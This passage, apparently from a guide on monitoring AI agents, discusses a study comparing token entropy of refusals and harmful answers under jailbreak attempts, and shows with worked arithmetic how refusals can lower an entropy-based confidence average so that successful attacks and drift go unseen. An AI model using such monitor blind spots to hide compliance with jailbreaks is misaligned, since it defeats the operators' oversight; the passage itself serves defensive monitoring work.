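Most jailbreaks that reach a well-trained model end in a refusal, and refusals affect confidence too. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, compared the average token entropy of refusals with that of harmful answers in 1,000 jailbreak attempts on four open-weight models:

| Model | Refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 |
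| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 |

Every model was more confident when it refused than when it gave a harmful answer, but the entropies of the two groups still overlap a good deal. If the entropies were normally distributed with similar spreads, differences of this size would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.66 to 0.76 for telling the groups apart.

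Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to training. They argue that repeated training on refusals teaches a model a few standard phrases, and that an attack that steers it away from them leaves it in less familiar territory. In their tests, words that acknowledged a risk had the lowest entropy, and words that signalled willingness to help had the highest. They conclude that models "know" when they should refuse. But part of the gap may arise simply because refusals use stock phrases such as "I can't help with that", while a detailed answer on almost any subject allows more choices of wording. Comparing refusals with harmful answers can't separate the two explanations, and a test that could would need harmless answers of similar length and detail.

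If ordinary replies also have higher entropy than refusals, a wave of failed attacks would raise an agent's average confidence. Suppose the ticket agent handles 400 tickets a day and its ordinary replies have an average entropy of 1.00. One day, 40 of the tickets are jailbreak attempts. The agent refuses 36 and complies with 4, with the entropies that Shen and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B. The day's average is then

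(360 × 1.00 + 36 × 0.477 + 4 × 1.161) / 400 = 0.95

The operator would see confidence rise on a day when four attacks succeeded. The refusals could also hide drift. If unfamiliar tickets had raised the entropy of ordinary replies to 1.05 on the same day, the overall average would be 1.00, the same as usual. The size of the effect depends on the entropy assumed for ordinary replies, and there would be no effect if ordinary replies were as predictable as refusals.

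An operator can avoid this by charting refusals separately and leaving them out of the average. A sudden increase in refusals is a warning that someone may be attacking the agent, and a count of refusals shows that increase more directly than any confidence score. The count wouldn't include injections that the agent silently ignores.

Shen and colleagues also used the entropy gap to train models. Each model wrote several responses to a prompt, and those with lower entropy received a higher reward. Because the confident responses were mostly refusals, the models learned to refuse more jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B resisted 84.3% of attacks before training and 99.1% afterwards, while its scores on mathematics and coding tests stayed about the same or improved slightly. Such training could affect a monitor, so, as with the agents that Hathidara trained, an operator would have to check afterwards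 that entropy still predicts mistakes, and would need a new baseline.
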